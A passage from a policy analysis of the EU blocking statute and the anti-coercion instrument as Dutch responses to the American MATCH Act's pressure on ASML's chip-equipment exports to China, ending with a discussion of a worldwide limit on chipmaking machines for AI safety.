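The EU has two laws meant to counter this kind of pressure. The older one, the blocking statute of 1996, responded to American sanctions that penalised European companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It bars European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and member states set the penalties for those that do. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and a company harmed because someone applies one of them can sue to recover its losses.

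The Commission can add a law to the annex through a delegated act, as it did in 2018 after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The Netherlands could ask the Commission to add the MATCH Act but could not add it itself.

A 2021 Court of Justice ruling shows the limits of the EU's blocking statute. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The Court held that the statute's ban on complying with those sanctions applied even without a specific American order, so a German court could annul the cancellation. But the German court also had to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause disproportionate losses to Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. A company can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if refusing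 would seriously harm its interests.

ASML would have good grounds to ask for that permission. If the Commission listed the MATCH Act, the company would break EU law by cancelling a Chinese order because of American controls, and American law by delivering it. The statute could not make an American supplier send ASML a part. The statute might help the Netherlands by giving the United States a reason to negotiate, but it could also harm ASML by leaving it caught in a dispute between governments.

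### The anti-coercion instrument

The other law, the anti-coercion instrument, took effect in December 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The MATCH Act fits this description closely, since the threat of American controls is meant to make the Netherlands adopt Dutch ones. Triggering the instrument takes several steps:

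- The Commission examines the case, on its own initiative or after a request, normally within four months.
- If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this by qualified majority, normally within eight weeks.
- The Commission then tries to persuade the other country to stop.
- If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, subject to a vote by a committee of member states.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on trade in services, and exclusion from public contracts. The Netherlands can ask the Commission to start, but it cannot make the finding or choose the response. It would need at least 14 other governments in the Council to agree.

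The examination and the Council's decision could take about six months, but the MATCH Act gives allies only five. The Commission could start earlier, because a threat is enough to open an examination, but it would have to show that the bill was a threat even though the United States had not yet used its powers.

Washington would reply that it was protecting its security and had offered to negotiate. Under the instrument, the Commission and the Council must consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it seriously tried to settle the matter. Keeping military technology from a rival is such a concern, but setting a deadline for an ally may still be an unacceptable way to act on it.

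European governments would also have to accept the economic risk. They rely on American software, weapons and AI models, and CSIS notes that allies fear Washington might respond to non-compliance by imposing tariffs or withholding weapons and intelligence. A government with no chip equipment industry might hesitate to risk this to protect ASML's business with Chinese customers.

### National control, dependence or a case for the EU

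Supporters of national control can point to the bill itself, under which American negotiators would have to deal with each "allied supplier country" rather than with the EU, and would certify each one separately. CSIS also notes that the EU has no equivalent of the American agency that enforces export controls.

The Netherlands could also meet much of the American demand quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, Dutch ministers adopted controls by order without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement or for legislators. This contradicts CSIS's claim that the government cannot impose controls that the Arrangement lacks, and that new ones would need extensive work by legislators. A general policy of refusing exports to China would be harder to square with the individual assessment that EU law requires, though the bill would accept other policies with the same practical effect.

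Freedom to act includes being able to refuse restrictions as well as agree to them quickly, and the dispute is about refusal. On that question, the evidence that the Netherlands depends on Washington is stronger. If the bill passes and the Dutch government refuses, ASML may lose the same Chinese sales under American law. The Dutch government would then mainly be choosing whether Dutch or American officials reject the applications. The history of the less precise immersion machines also suggests dependence, because the Dutch government regained control over them by adopting restrictions.

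This dependence has limits. American chipmakers need ASML's machines, and a serious break would hurt both countries. The softer servicing rule suggests that Congress weighs the downsides of its demands, though Faisal does not say who obtained the change. The Dutch government also kept control of licences for equipment it had listed, and it spent most of 2026 opposing the bill without losing its exemption from the American rules.

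China also limits Dutch choices. Beijing denounced the plan to put the bills in the defence law, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to CSIS, new Chinese regulations of April 2026 combined export controls and measures against foreign sanctions in one framework. The Nexperia affair gives the Dutch cabinet reason to take the risk of Chinese retaliation seriously.

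Those who want EU control can argue that a country of 18 million people should not face the United States or China alone. The dispute supports their case on retaliation, which only the Union can organise. It is weaker evidence for moving licensing decisions to Brussels, because a European licensing office would face the same American law and the same dependence on parts from San Diego. The office could perhaps resist for longer, since the United States would have more to lose in a conflict with the whole Union, but only if the member states agreed to take the risk.

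The dispute therefore suggests that the Netherlands has real freedom to restrict sales further but much less freedom to keep selling against American wishes, although EU support could give it somewhat more. The freedom to restrict sales matters more for a limit on chipmaking machines.

### A limit adopted for AI safety

The MATCH Act's sponsors want China to have fewer advanced chips and America and its allies to stay ahead in AI, which is a different aim from making AI safer for everyone. The Senate bill refers to AI's effect on military power, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, endorsed it as a way to preserve the US lead in AI. Some of the bill's supporters might well oppose a worldwide limit, because it would also restrict American chip factories.

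Dutch opposition to the bill is poor evidence that the Netherlands would reject a worldwide limit. The objection to coercion would not apply to a limit that governments negotiated freely. Jetten thinks existing rules are sufficient as controls on China, but those rules were not designed to slow AI development. Roger Dassen's warning about Chinese competitors would be much weaker if China accepted the same limit and inspectors could check its factories. If China did not join, the warning would be more serious, because Chinese toolmakers could expand while ASML could not.

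The economic objection would remain, but its strength would depend on the limit. If ASML's EUV output stayed at the 2026 level, the company would lose €4 billion or more in 2027. That is less than the highest estimates for the MATCH Act, though a freeze on DUV machines would add to the loss. A stricter cap could cost far more, and it would hurt customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well as China.

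The dispute shows that a Dutch cabinet will defend ASML's sales against the United States, the Netherlands' most important ally, even if this somewhat strains relations. Earlier cabinets, however, accepted lost sales when they found a security reason convincing. During the dispute, nobody appears to have publicly asked the present cabinet whether the risks of advanced AI could be such a reason.

American pressure would also work differently against a worldwide limit. Export controls can stop ASML from selling machines but cannot force it to sell them, so if the Netherlands limited deliveries to American factories and the United States objected, it would have to use other means, such as tariffs or withholding parts. Tariffs would probably fall on other member states too, which would give them a strong interest in the Dutch decision.
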